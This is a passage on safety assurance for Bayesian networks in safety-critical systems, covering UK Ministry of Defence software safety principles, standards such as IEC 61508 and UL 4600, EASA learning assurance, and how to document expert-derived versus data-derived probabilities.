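The UK Ministry of Defence's software safety principles apply to both kinds of network. They require developers to define safety requirements, preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down into more detailed ones, satisfy them, and deal with any hazardous behaviour of the software. The confidence needed depends on how much the software contributes to risk. Douthwaite argues that these principles stay the same for Bayesian networks, but the work needed to meet them changes. Preserving intent is probably the hardest principle to meet, because nobody breaks the shutdown requirement down into instructions for each table entry. In the argument above, the evidence about the source, graph and tables has to show instead that the network preserves the requirement's intent.

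More detailed standards gave developers less help. In 2018 Douthwaite noted that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommended against using AI. Douthwaite also found no standard that covered how developers build the models themselves. Two years later, McDermid and Jia wrote that standards lagged well behind the technology. They thought even newer ones, such as the US standard UL 4600, generally set requirements around the machine-learning parts without making clear what evidence would satisfy them.

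EASA has since moved towards treating learned components separately, with its "learning assurance" and its 2025 proposal on data-driven systems. These measures appear to cover a network whose tables were counted from data, but not one whose graph and tables came entirely from experts.

This boundary makes sense for evidence about learning algorithms, but it is a poor guide to risk. An expert who has only seen tray fires could give the flame sensor the same wrong entry of 0.90 as a counting program would. Many networks mix the two sources. Engineers draw the arrows, most of the probabilities come from records, and a few for rare events come from expert judgement. For these networks, the developer should record where each arrow and table entry came from and choose evidence that suits each source.
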